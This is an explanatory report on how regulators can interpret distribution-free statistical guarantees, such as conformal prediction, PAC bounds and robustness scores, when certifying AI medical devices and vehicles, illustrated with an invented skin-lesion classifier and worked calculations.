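# How regulators should weigh distribution-free statistical guarantees in AI certification

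## What these guarantees are and where certification meets them

A distribution-free guarantee is a probability statement about a predictive system that holds whatever the shape of the data distribution, provided the data were sampled as the statement assumes. The best-known way to get one is conformal prediction, which turns the output of any predictive model into a prediction set, which is a list of labels or a range of values instead of a single answer. A maker who uses it can state, for instance, that the system's list of diagnoses contains the right one for at least 90% of patients. To make this claim, the maker does not have to show that the model is good or that its errors follow a bell curve.

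People who certify medical devices, vehicles and other high-risk AI systems have to decide how much weight to give a statement like this. The mathematics is sound and short enough to check by hand. The problems are mostly with the conditions the guarantee requires and with how relevant an average over many patients is to the harm that worries the regulator.

This report uses one invented device as its example throughout. The device sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis (a rough patch that can turn cancerous), and four harmless conditions (ordinary mole, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesion). A doctor photographs the lesion and the device displays a prediction set. The maker calibrated the device on one photograph from each of 500 patients at three hospitals, and claims 90% coverage. Coverage is the share of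 cases whose prediction set contains the true answer.

### Why the model's own confidence is not enough

For each photograph, a classifier of this sort computes seven raw scores, and a last step called softmax rescales them into positive numbers that add up to one. "Melanoma 0.83" then looks like an 83% chance of melanoma, but softmax does not guarantee that it is. Training pushes up the number for the correct label on the training photographs, and in a large network it can keep rising towards 1 long after the network has in effect memorised them. Among new patients who get a 0.83, the true share with melanoma may be 83%, or it may be 60%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, treat softmax outputs as a heuristic that may be "arbitrarily overfit or otherwise untrustworthy". Kladny, Schölkopf and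 colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, list stated confidence that fails to match the true chance of being right among the persistent faults of medical models.

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) uses weather forecasts to illustrate a simple test for this fault. If a forecaster gave a 70% to 80% chance of rain on each of 50 days and it rained on 38 of them, the forecasts were about right. If it rained on only 20, nobody should rely on them. Statisticians call a forecaster who passes this test "well calibrated". In this field, "calibration" also means the step that sets a conformal method's threshold, and a reviewer will meet both uses in the same file.

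Conformal prediction gives the maker a cut-off for the model's scores, chosen by looking at how large those scores tend to be for the true answer in cases the model has never seen. It does not correct the scores, so a 0.83 is as unreliable as it was before.

### Split conformal prediction by hand

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used version of the method, largely because the maker has to train the model only once. The older "full" version refits the model for every label that a new case might have. The split version has four steps.

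1. **Train.** The maker divides the labelled cases into a training set and a calibration set, trains the model on the first, and then freezes it. The calibration set is the group of labelled cases kept out of training and used to fix the threshold.
2. **Score.** For each of the n calibration cases, the maker computes a nonconformity score, a number for how badly the true label fits the case according to the model. A simple choice is one minus the model's number for the true label, so that a confident correct answer scores near 0 and a bad mistake scores near 1.
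3. **Set the threshold.** The maker picks a miscoverage level α, the permitted share of cases whose prediction set misses the true answer. For 90% coverage α is 0.1. The threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest calibration score, where the brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
4. **Predict.** For a new patient, the device works out the score that each possible label would have, and puts into the prediction set every label whose score is no larger than the threshold.

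Suppose the maker of the skin-lesion device had only 19 calibration patients, and that their scores, in order, were:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.39, 0.46, 0.55, 0.63, **0.72**, 0.91

With α = 0.1, the rule gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.72. The set includes a label if the model's number for it is at least 0.28, since one minus that number is then at most 0.72.

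For one new patient, the model gives melanoma 0.41, mole 0.35 and benign keratosis 0.12, with the remaining 0.12 spread over the other four labels. The prediction set is melanoma and mole. For a second patient, the model gives mole 0.93, and the set contains only that label. For a third, the probabilities are nearly even, with none above 0.25, and the set is empty. An empty set is a legitimate output with this score, though it can look like a malfunction. Because it never contains the true label, it counts toward the permitted 10% of misses, and the maker has to decide what to show the doctor in that case.

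Other scores are possible. When the model predicts a quantity, such as the distance to a pedestrian, the usual starting point is the size of the model's error. The prediction set is then the model's estimate plus or minus the threshold. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score function the most important decision in applying the method, since a poor one produces sets too large to be useful.

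### Why exchangeability is enough

The procedure assumes only that the calibration cases and the future case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Cases drawn independently from one population are exchangeable. Names drawn at random from a fixed register without replacement are also exchangeable, even though each draw affects the next, so exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent sampling from one population.

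This suffices because, if the 19 calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. Assuming for the moment that no two scores are equal, each rank has probability 1/20. The new patient's true diagnosis enters the prediction set when its score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score, which happens exactly when that score is among the 18 smallest of all 20. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%, and ties can only raise it.

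That is the whole proof, apart from routine details. In general, the coverage is at least ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is never below 1−α. Angelopoulos and Bates also show that, without ties, coverage is at most 1−α + 1/(n+1), so the method does not achieve its guarantee by being excessively cautious.

The "+1" counts the new patient, whose score is ranked along with the calibration scores. A maker who forgot it might take 90% of 19, which is 17.1, round down to the 17th smallest score, and get coverage of 17/20, or 85%. With fewer than nine calibration patients, the score that the 90% rule requires does not exist, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains every label. The guarantee still holds, but the sets are useless. For the device as built, with 500 calibration scores, 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score and the coverage is 451/501, just above 90%.

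The coverage guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy. If the model's scores were random noise, the sets would be random groups of labels, still large enough to include the right one nine times in ten. A device that listed all seven diagnoses for every patient would reach 100% coverage. A coverage figure alone is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything about skin. To judge whether it has, and whether the device is useful, a reviewer also needs to know the size of the sets.

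The argument depends on how the maker obtained the cases. If some calibration photographs were also in the training set, the model would fit them unusually well, so their scores and the threshold would be too low. The argument also fails under distribution shift, as when the clinics that buy the device use a different camera or see patients with darker skin or earlier disease. A new patient's score is then no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. The 90% is also a marginal figure, an average over all patients and all the calibration sets that the maker might have drawn. It is not the chance that a particular patient's prediction set is right, and it need not be the exact coverage of the one device on sale.

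### PAC bounds, and where the methods come from

A second family of guarantees is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A PAC guarantee is a bound on the error rate that holds with confidence 1−δ over the data drawn. The simplest case needs only a frozen device and a fresh test set of n independent cases. If the observed error rate is r, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with confidence 1−δ, a true error rate of at most r + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Suppose the maker tests the skin-lesion device on 500 new patients and the prediction set misses the true diagnosis in 50 of them, an observed rate of 10%. With δ = 0.05 the added margin is about 5.5 percentage points, so the maker may state with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 15.5%. An exact binomial calculation lowers the bound to about 12.5% on the same data. "Probably" refers to the 5% of possible test sets that would mislead,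 and "approximately correct" to the error rate that the bound still allows. Unlike the conformal figure, the bound applies to the specific device the maker tested.

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. Angelopoulos and Bates trace its roots to Vovk's student years in Moscow under Andrey Kolmogorov, who was interested in what it means for a finite sequence to be random. Exchangeability and the nonconformity score both grew out of that work, the score from a measure of how atypical one element of a sequence is. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues described the split version in 2002. Much of the mathematics is older still and close to that of tolerance intervals, which some reviewers will know from engineering statistics. The PAC idea came separately from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who introduced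 it in 1984 as part of a theory of what a machine can learn from examples.

### Where a claim enters a certification file

Regulators approve products, and a guarantee is at most one piece of the evidence they consider. One attraction for an assessor is that a second party can check the calculation independently. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis et al., 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, includes conformal prediction as a borderline case among techniques that produce such evidence. An assessor who has the 500 scores can recompute the threshold in a spreadsheet, but that won't show whether the 500 patients resemble next year's patients.

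**Medical devices in the United States.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the decision itself, and what it requires before sale depends on the device's risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. Most were of moderate risk and came through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the de novo route, while a high-risk one needs premarket approval, backed by clinical evidence. A maker could use a statistical claim in several parts of its submission. The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), asks for confidence intervals on all performance estimates, an account of how the maker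 set any thresholds and calibrated the model's output, and information on how uncertain the device's outputs are. It also asks for test data that the developers had no access to, generally from sites that did not supply the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. The maker of the skin-lesion device has data from three hospitals, but used it to set the threshold. On a natural reading, those 500 patients are development data, and the maker would need other patients to test the 90% claim. The guidance is not yet final, but the agency has made finishing it a priority for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

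**Medical devices in the European Union.** Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer of a device above the lowest risk class generally applies to a notified body rather than to a central agency like the FDA. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that a product meets legal requirements before sale. It audits the manufacturer's quality system, examines the technical documentation and clinical evaluation, and issues a certificate if it finds that the device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. The manufacturer then declares conformity and applies the CE mark. A coverage claim would normally appear in the software validation records and the clinical evaluation, and in the instructions for use if doctors are meant to rely on it. It could also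 appear in the post-market surveillance plan, as a figure that the manufacturer commits to keep measuring.

**Vehicles.** In the EU and in other countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, a national authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, based on tests that a technical service carries out or witnesses. A test track can reproduce only a small part of what an automated vehicle will meet on the road, so for these vehicles the authority also examines how the manufacturer manages safety and its safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own compliance with federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. In either system, a distribution-free guarantee is most likely to support one claim in the safety case,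 such as that the range the camera system gives for the distance to a pedestrian contains the true distance in 99% of video frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the number of frames is a poor measure of how much independent evidence the manufacturer has.

**The EU AI Act** regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. Providers often do this themselves, using an internal checklist of legal requirements, but a notified body assesses certain systems, including some biometric ones. A provider would present a coverage claim in the technical documentation, as evidence of accuracy and robustness, and among the accuracy figures it must declare in the instructions for use. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation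 has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and other high-risk duties to August 2028. *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Wery, 2026), an analysis of the political deal behind the amendments, describes the removal of some double regulation. This may affect the skin-lesion device, which is primarily a medical device, so a reviewer should check the amended text before assuming that the AI Act and the medical device rules both apply in full.

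## Identifying what the applicant's guarantee promises

Two companies could each calibrate a skin-lesion device on 500 patients, write "90% guaranteed" in the file, and mean different things. The first might mean that coverage averages 90% over all the calibration sets it could have drawn. The second might mean that it is 95% confident that the device it sells covers at least 90% of patients. A third company could use the same words for a limit on an average penalty that counts a missed melanoma more heavily than a missed mole. To tell these claims apart, a reviewer should ask for the formula and work out which parts are random.

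### The average device and the device on sale

The standard conformal claim is marginal coverage:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Here X is a new patient's photograph, Y is the true diagnosis and C(X) is the prediction set. Both the new patient and the calibration set are random, and the only assumption is exchangeability. The guarantee means that if we repeatedly drew 500 calibration patients, set the threshold and tried the device on one new patient, the prediction set would contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time. Kladny and colleagues point out that this fits a clinic that recalibrates its device on fresh patients before each round of use. In practice the maker calibrates the device once, and doctors then use it on thousands of people.

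Those people need to know the coverage of the one device in front of them. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that split conformal prediction gives a guarantee about this too, without any change to the method:

P( coverage of this device ≥ 1 − E ) ≥ 1 − δ

This formula has one probability inside another. The inner probability, coverage, is over future patients with the calibration set held fixed, and the outer one is over the draw of the calibration set. E is the miss rate that the maker can vouch for, and δ is the chance that an unlucky calibration set makes the statement false. The patients must be independent draws from one population, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

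E is the smallest true miss rate at which the probability of seeing at most ⌊α(n+1) − 1⌋ misses among n patients is no more than δ, where the brackets mean "round down". For 500 patients and α = 0.1, the limit is 49 misses, and with δ = 0.05, E is about 12.3%. The first company may therefore add, with no new data, that it is 95% confident that its device covers at least 87.7% of patients. Vovk's simpler formula, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, gives only 84.5%.

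In the method from *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020), the maker first chooses the miss rate it wants to guarantee, say 10%, and the confidence level, say 95%. It then finds the largest number of calibration misses such that this many or fewer would occur less than 5% of the time if the true miss rate were 10%. For 500 patients that number is 38, so the threshold is the 462nd smallest score, whereas the ordinary conformal rule uses the 451st. Park and colleagues note that their theorem is equivalent to Vovk's.

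The first two companies' thresholds are eleven places apart in a sorted list of scores. The first company uses the 451st score, which gives an average coverage of 90.0% over possible calibration sets and a 48% chance that the particular device on sale falls short of 90%. The second uses the 462nd, which raises the average to 92.2% and lowers the chance of falling short to about 4%, but gives doctors longer lists of diagnoses. A reviewer who can't tell from the prose which claim an applicant is making can ask which score it used as the threshold.

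The vocabulary is a further source of confusion. Vovk writes "training conditional" for what other authors call "calibration-conditional", and Park and colleagues call their prediction sets "confidence sets". The word "conditional" alone tells a reviewer little, because Vovk also defines coverage conditional on the object (here, the photograph) and on the label. A label-conditional guarantee has the form

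P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every diagnosis y

and the maker gets it by computing a separate threshold from the calibration patients who have each diagnosis. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists group-conditional validity as another variant. An applicant who claims "conditional coverage" should say what it is conditional on.

### When the promise is about a loss

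Coverage treats all misses alike. Several newer methods replace the miss with a loss, a number that the maker assigns to each kind of mistake, and bound the average loss, which statisticians call the risk. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give the example of a brain scan, where leaving a stroke off the list costs 100 and leaving off "normal" costs 0.1. Their guarantee is

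P( risk of this device ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the outer probability is again over the draw of the calibration set. They assume independent draws from one population, and a loss that never rises when the set grows. For each possible threshold, the maker computes an upper confidence bound on the risk. It then picks the threshold giving the smallest sets for which that bound, and the bound for every more cautious threshold, is below α. If the loss is simply 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the result is a PAC prediction set, and Bates and colleagues advise always using the exact binomial bound in that case.

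A correct reading of the guarantee is "We are 95% confident that this device's average loss, on the attached scale, is at most α." The number means very little without the scale. Suppose the maker of the skin-lesion device sets the loss at 1 for a missed melanoma and 0.1 for any other miss, and that one patient in ten has melanoma. A device that misses half of all melanomas and nothing else has an average loss of 0.05, and so does one that catches every melanoma but misses 56% of everything else.

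Some error rates, such as the share of displayed labels that are wrong, can go up or down as the list grows. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles these by treating calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. The maker lists candidate settings and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that the true risk is above α. Rejecting the hypothesis certifies the setting. Each extra test is another chance for a bad setting to pass by luck, so the maker has to correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of settings, so with δ = 0.05 and 20 settings, each needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. Alternatively, the maker can test the settings in a fixed order at the full 5% level and stop at the first that fails, provided it chose the order without looking at the calibration data. The guarantee has the same form as the one from Bates and colleagues,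 and also needs independent draws. If no setting passes, the method returns nothing and the applicant has no guarantee to submit. A reviewer should ask for the full list of settings, including those that failed, and for evidence of when the maker fixed the order.

Conformal risk control sounds almost identical but makes a weaker promise:

E[ loss on the next patient ] ≤ α

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) takes the expected loss over both the new patient and the calibration set, as in marginal coverage. The maker adds up the losses of the n calibration patients, adds the largest possible loss B to stand for the new patient, and divides by n+1. It then chooses the least cautious setting at which the result is at most α. The method requires exchangeability and a loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the sets grow. With a loss of 1 for a miss and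 0 otherwise, it gives exactly the ordinary conformal threshold.

The paper tests the method on photographs of gut polyps, where the loss is the share of a polyp's pixels that the system fails to mark and the target is 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for checking, the loss averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the target, but many of the individual splits must have exceeded 10%. Regulators can quickly tell the two kinds of "risk control" apart by checking the file for a δ. If there is none, the claim is probably about an average over calibrations, not about the device on sale.

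The condition that the loss never rises is easy to overlook, but the same paper proves that if it fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever α the maker chose. The maker can restore the guarantee by replacing each patient's loss at a given setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, though this may make the sets much larger. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) contrasts this with a second method, which adjusts the average loss instead and compares it directly with α, without the finite-sample correction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives risk control from stability, which roughly means that leaving one case out hardly changes the result. An applicant whose loss can rise should say which of these methods it relies on, and if it relies on stability, it must show that its algorithm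 is stable.

### PAC-Bayes certificates

The methods so far need labelled cases that the maker kept out of training. PAC-Bayes methods aim to let the maker train and certify on the same data. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, use this bound, which holds with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of n independent cases:

kl( observed error ‖ true error ) ≤ [ KL(Q ‖ Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n

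Both kl and KL measure how far apart two distributions are. Q₀ is a distribution over the network's weights that the maker fixes without using the data that the bound is computed from, and Q is the distribution that training produces. The certificate gets weaker as training moves Q further from Q₀.

The "error" in this formula is that of a randomised predictor, which draws new weights from Q for every case. A product normally ships with one fixed set of weights, which the certificate does not cover. The certificate means we are 95% confident that a version of the model that draws random weights for each case errs at most as often as the bound states. Reviewers should also check which error the applicant has bounded. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, for example, train with a smooth substitute for the error rate, so they have to compute a separate certificate for the error rate itself.

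The bounds are also loose. With 500 cases, an observed error of 10%, δ = 0.05 and weights that training has not moved, so that KL is zero, the certificate is 15.7%. The exact binomial bound for a plain test with the same result is 12.5%. Any real training makes the certificate worse. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, describe the best such bounds for neural networks as "significantly weaker" than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data. A maker can tighten the bounds by using some of the data to choose Q₀, but García-Pérez and colleagues say that on harder tasks this amounts to a more complicated version of an ordinary train-test split.

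### What a plain test already provides

The plain alternative is a fresh test of the frozen device, with the exact binomial bound (also called the Clopper–Pearson bound) on its failure rate. If the device fails on k of n new patients, the upper limit is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly δ:

P( at most k failures in n cases, if the true rate is p ) = δ

Only the draw of test patients is random. They must be drawn independently from the population of interest, and their data must not have been used to build or adjust the device. If these conditions hold, the maker can say, "We are 95% confident that this device fails in at most a proportion p of cases." The bound applies to any failure an assessor can count, such as a wrong single diagnosis, a prediction set that omits the true label, or a pedestrian that a camera system misses.

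To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 10%, a device tested on 500 patients may miss no more than 38. The same calculation gave the number used to set the PAC prediction set's threshold. Vovk notes that the test and the conformal bound are similar, but that the test uses the number of errors observed, while the bound uses approximately the number expected. Vovk adds that researchers have found the held-out estimate "surprisingly difficult to beat".

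A conformal method mainly adds control over the error rate. If a test shows that a device's single diagnosis is wrong for a quarter of patients, the maker can report that figure or try to build a better model. A conformal method also lets the maker choose a 10% miss rate in advance and reach it by having the device list more diagnoses, with longer lists when the model is less sure.

The test can expose mistakes that the conformal theorem assumes are absent, such as training photographs in the calibration set or a threshold set one rank too low, but only if the test patients are new. The maker chose the threshold so that 451 of the 500 calibration patients would fall within it, so an "observed coverage of 90.2%" on those patients is not evidence of coverage on new ones. In the strongest file, the maker would set the threshold on one group of patients and compute an exact binomial bound from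 another.

### Claims that are distribution-free in name only

A reviewer can catch some false claims with arithmetic. If a device has no failures on 500 independent cases, the exact binomial upper bound on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 0.6%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. With 500 calibration cases, split conformal prediction gives a finite threshold only if the target error rate α is at least 1/501, or about 0.2%. An applicant who claims a 0.01% failure rate from 500 patients has made an additional assumption.

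The usual signs that a guarantee relies on a distributional assumption or a large-sample approximation are a fitted curve, a z-score, a goodness-of-fit test, or the words "normal", "Gaussian" and "asymptotic". Distribution-free methods can have them too. For example, the exact p-values in *Learn then Test* require a loss with an upper limit. For other losses, the paper uses the central limit theorem, which gives p-values that are only approximately right at any given sample size.

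RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) is a more instructive case, because its developers designed it with certification in mind, and Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose it as the basis of a legal certificate. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, set out to measure how often small random disturbances, such as scratches on a lens, would make a classifier confidently wrong. The method works on one input at a time:

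1. **Disturb.** The assessor takes a photograph and makes many copies, changing each at random by no more than a set amount ε.
2. **Score.** The network classifies each copy, and the assessor records the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label, meaning any label other than its answer for the original photograph.
3. **Check the shape.** An Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to the tails of a distribution, compares these scores with a normal curve. If they do not fit, the assessor applies a Box–Cox transformation, which raises every score to a suitable power or takes logarithms, and tests again. If they still do not fit, the method reports failure.
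4. **Read off the tail.** The assessor computes the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and uses the normal curve to find the probability that a score stays below a chosen confidence δ.

In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A limit of 0.6 lies about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a robustness score of about 96%.

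The last step assumes normality, and its result depends mostly on that assumption. Levy and Katz explain that confident errors are too rare to count directly with a reasonable number of samples. Their main experiments drew 1,000 copies of each image. If none of the 1,000 copies crossed the limit, an exact binomial bound would support a failure rate of at most 0.3%. Any lower figure must come from the fitted curve, in a region where there may be no data.

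Levy and Katz overstate what the Anderson–Darling test does when they argue that it keeps the method sound by stopping the assessor from treating an abnormal distribution as normal. Passing the test means only that the sample showed no clear departure from normality, and the scores could still depart from it in the far tail. They can't be exactly normal in any case, since a confidence lies between 0 and 1 and a normal distribution is unbounded. The transformation is also needed often. Only 1,282 of the 10,000 test images had scores that passed as normal without it, and even with it the method returned no result for 18% of the queries in one experiment and about 10% in another.

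*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA to estimate robustness for a whole category. The method draws representative images from the category, runs RoMA on those the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that the average is off by more than five percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality is distribution-free, but it requires a range that the scores cannot leave, and robustness scores are only certain to stay between 0 and 1. Levy and colleagues used a narrower range of five standard deviations either side of the mean, which they justified by normality. For their least certain category, they reported a chance below 0.16%. With the full range and 100 images, the same inequality gives a bound of 61%.

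Comparisons with exact answers are encouraging but limited. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) checked RoMA against a method that computes the exact probability. The results agreed to within 1% wherever the exact method finished in 24 hours. However, the networks were small, and an error of up to one percentage point is far too large to confirm a failure rate of one in ten thousand. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is lost when the scores are not normally distributed, even if the estimate turns out to be accurate. They suggest conformal prediction and distribution-free inequalities for future work.

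Two more details could mislead a reviewer. Levy and Katz stress that RoMA makes no assumptions about the network's internal structure, which is true but has no bearing on how the scores are distributed. The letter δ stands for the chance of an unlucky sample in a PAC guarantee, a confidence limit in RoMA, and the acceptable failure rate in Levy and Perl's proposal.

RoMA also measures whether an answer stays the same under small disturbances, rather than whether it is correct. The network in the gRoMA experiment was right on 93.7% of test images, but its robustness scores by category ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%.

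### Formal verification

All the guarantees above allow some failures and limit how often they occur. Formal verification aims to rule them out within a specified region. A typical property, for a photograph x₀ and a permitted change ε, is

for every x within ε of x₀, the network gives x the same label as x₀

Nothing in this statement is random. A solver works through the network's equations and either proves the property or finds an input that breaks it. A second tool can check either result, as Kekatos and colleagues require of a formal method. The proof covers every input in the region, including any that an attacker chooses. Neither conformal prediction nor RoMA covers inputs chosen by an attacker.

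The proof takes a lot of computation. The general problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of known methods grows very rapidly with the size of the network. The solver also needs the network's weights, which a maker may not want to hand over. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, and the best-known success is an aircraft collision-avoidance network with about 300. By contrast, an assessor can apply a statistical method to a network of any size without access to its weights.

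The proof is also narrow. A solver could prove that no slight change in brightness alters the device's diagnosis for any of 500 photographs, even if all 500 diagnoses are wrong. The next patient's photograph will almost certainly not be a slightly brighter or darker version of any of the 500, so the proof won't cover it. Even with a valid 90% coverage guarantee, a device may give a different answer when someone alters a few pixels, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

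### Wording that each claim supports

The figures below are for the skin-lesion device, with 95% confidence wherever the claim involves a confidence level.

| Claim | What is random | What it assumes | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal conformal coverage | The new patient and the calibration set | Exchangeability | "Averaged over possible calibration sets, the list contains the right diagnosis for at least 90% of patients." |
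| Calibration-conditional coverage (451st score) | The calibration set; coverage is over future patients | Independent draws from one population | "We are 95% confident that this device covers at least 87.7% of patients." |
| PAC prediction set (462nd score) | As above | As above | "We are 95% confident that this device covers at least 90% of patients." |
| Risk-controlling prediction set | The calibration set; risk is over future patients | Independent draws; a loss that never rises as sets grow | "We are 95% confident that this device's average loss, on the attached scale, is at most 0.1." |
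| Learn then Test | As above | Independent draws; a correction for every setting tried | "We are 95% confident that this device's rate of the stated error is at most 10%." |
| Conformal risk control | The new patient and the calibration set | Exchangeability; a bounded loss that never rises as sets grow | "Averaged over possible calibration sets, the expected loss on the attached scale is at most 0.1." |
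| PAC-Bayes certificate | The data sample; the weights, redrawn for each case | Independent draws; a starting distribution fixed without those data | "We are 95% confident that a randomised version of this model errs in at most the stated share of cases." |
| Exact binomial bound (50 misses in 500) | The test patients | Independent draws; a device frozen before the test | "We are 95% confident that this device misses the right diagnosis for at most 12.5% of patients." |
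| RoMA score | Random changes to one photograph | Normal scores, possibly after transformation | "If the scores follow the fitted curve, this share of random changes up to ε causes no confident change of diagnosis." |
| gRoMA score | The sampled photographs and the changes to them | As for RoMA; representative photographs; a range for the scores | "Under the stated assumptions, this is the average robustness of correctly classified photographs in this category." |
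| Formal verification | Nothing | A correct solver and an exact description of the network | "No change up to ε alters the device's diagnosis for this photograph." |

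## Checking that the calibration set is large enough

The marginal guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, so a maker who calibrates a device on ten patients can claim "90% coverage" just as a maker with ten thousand can. This can mislead a reviewer, although advocates of conformal prediction often count it as an advantage. When the calibration set is small, the coverage of the one device on sale can be far from the average that the guarantee describes.

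### How far one device can stray

The coverage of a finished device depends on its threshold. If the true diagnosis scores no higher than the threshold for 87% of future patients, coverage is 87%.

Suppose that the scores are continuous, so that no two are equal, and that the patients are independent draws from one population. Now replace each calibration score with the share of the population that scores lower. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the original scores. The device's coverage is the k-th smallest of the n shares, where k is the rank of the threshold, and the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers has a known distribution:

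coverage of one device ~ Beta(k, n+1−k)

Mean coverage is k/(n+1), which is the marginal guarantee. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the same distribution for the share of patients covered across infinitely many future cases, assuming only exchangeability. If scores can tie, coverage tends to be higher, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a Beta distribution is then a lower bound.

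A reviewer can work out any probability from this with a spreadsheet's binomial function. Coverage is below some level c when at least k of the n calibration scores fall in the lowest fraction c of the population, so

P( coverage < c ) = P( at least k successes in n trials, each with probability c )

For a 90% target, this gives:

| Calibration patients (n) | Rank of threshold (k) | Average coverage | Middle 90% of devices | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
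|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 74.1% to 99.5% | 35% | 20% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 82.6% to 96.0% | 43% | 11% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 86.4% to 93.3% | 47% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 451 | 90.0% | 87.7% to 92.1% | 48% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 88.4% to 91.5% | 48% | under 0.1% |

As the calibration set grows, the chance that coverage falls below 90% rises towards one half, but the likely shortfall gets smaller. The variance of coverage is roughly α(1−α)/(n+2), where α is the target error rate (here 10%) and n is the number of patients in the calibration set, so the maker needs about four times as many patients to halve the spread.

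### The colon-tissue experiment

Kladny and colleagues, whose criticism of the marginal guarantee came up in the previous section, tested that guarantee on small, non-overlapping patches from microscope images of stained colon tissue. The model had to assign each patch to one of nine tissue types, two of which are associated with colorectal cancer. The researchers trained the model on 10,000 patches and divided the rest into two parts. They split one part into many separate calibration sets of between 10 and 200 patches, and calibrated the model on each set with a 90% coverage target. They used the other part to measure the coverage after each calibration.

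Average coverage was above 90%, as the theorem requires. But with 10 patches per set, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%.

This is easy to check by hand. With ten calibration cases, the threshold is the 10th smallest score, which is the largest. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten scores fall in the lowest 85% of the population, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197. Any device calibrated on ten independent cases therefore runs about the same risk, so the result is not specific to colon tissue. Kladny and colleagues report that the shortfall disappears at 200 patches, but by the formula coverage still falls below 85% in about one calibration in 70.

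They conclude that the marginal guarantee is mathematically valid, but that its practical value depends on the size of the calibration set. A clinic that calibrates once and relies on this guarantee could place unjustified trust in its system's safety, and patients could be harmed. They recommend the calibration-conditional guarantee instead, but consider it informative only for very large calibration sets.

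That last judgement looks too pessimistic. A maker may claim, with 95% confidence, the lower ends of the ranges in the table, which are 74.1% coverage with 10 patients, 82.6% with 50 and 86.4% with 200. Whether 86.4% is good enough depends on the harm, but 200 patients is not a very large study.

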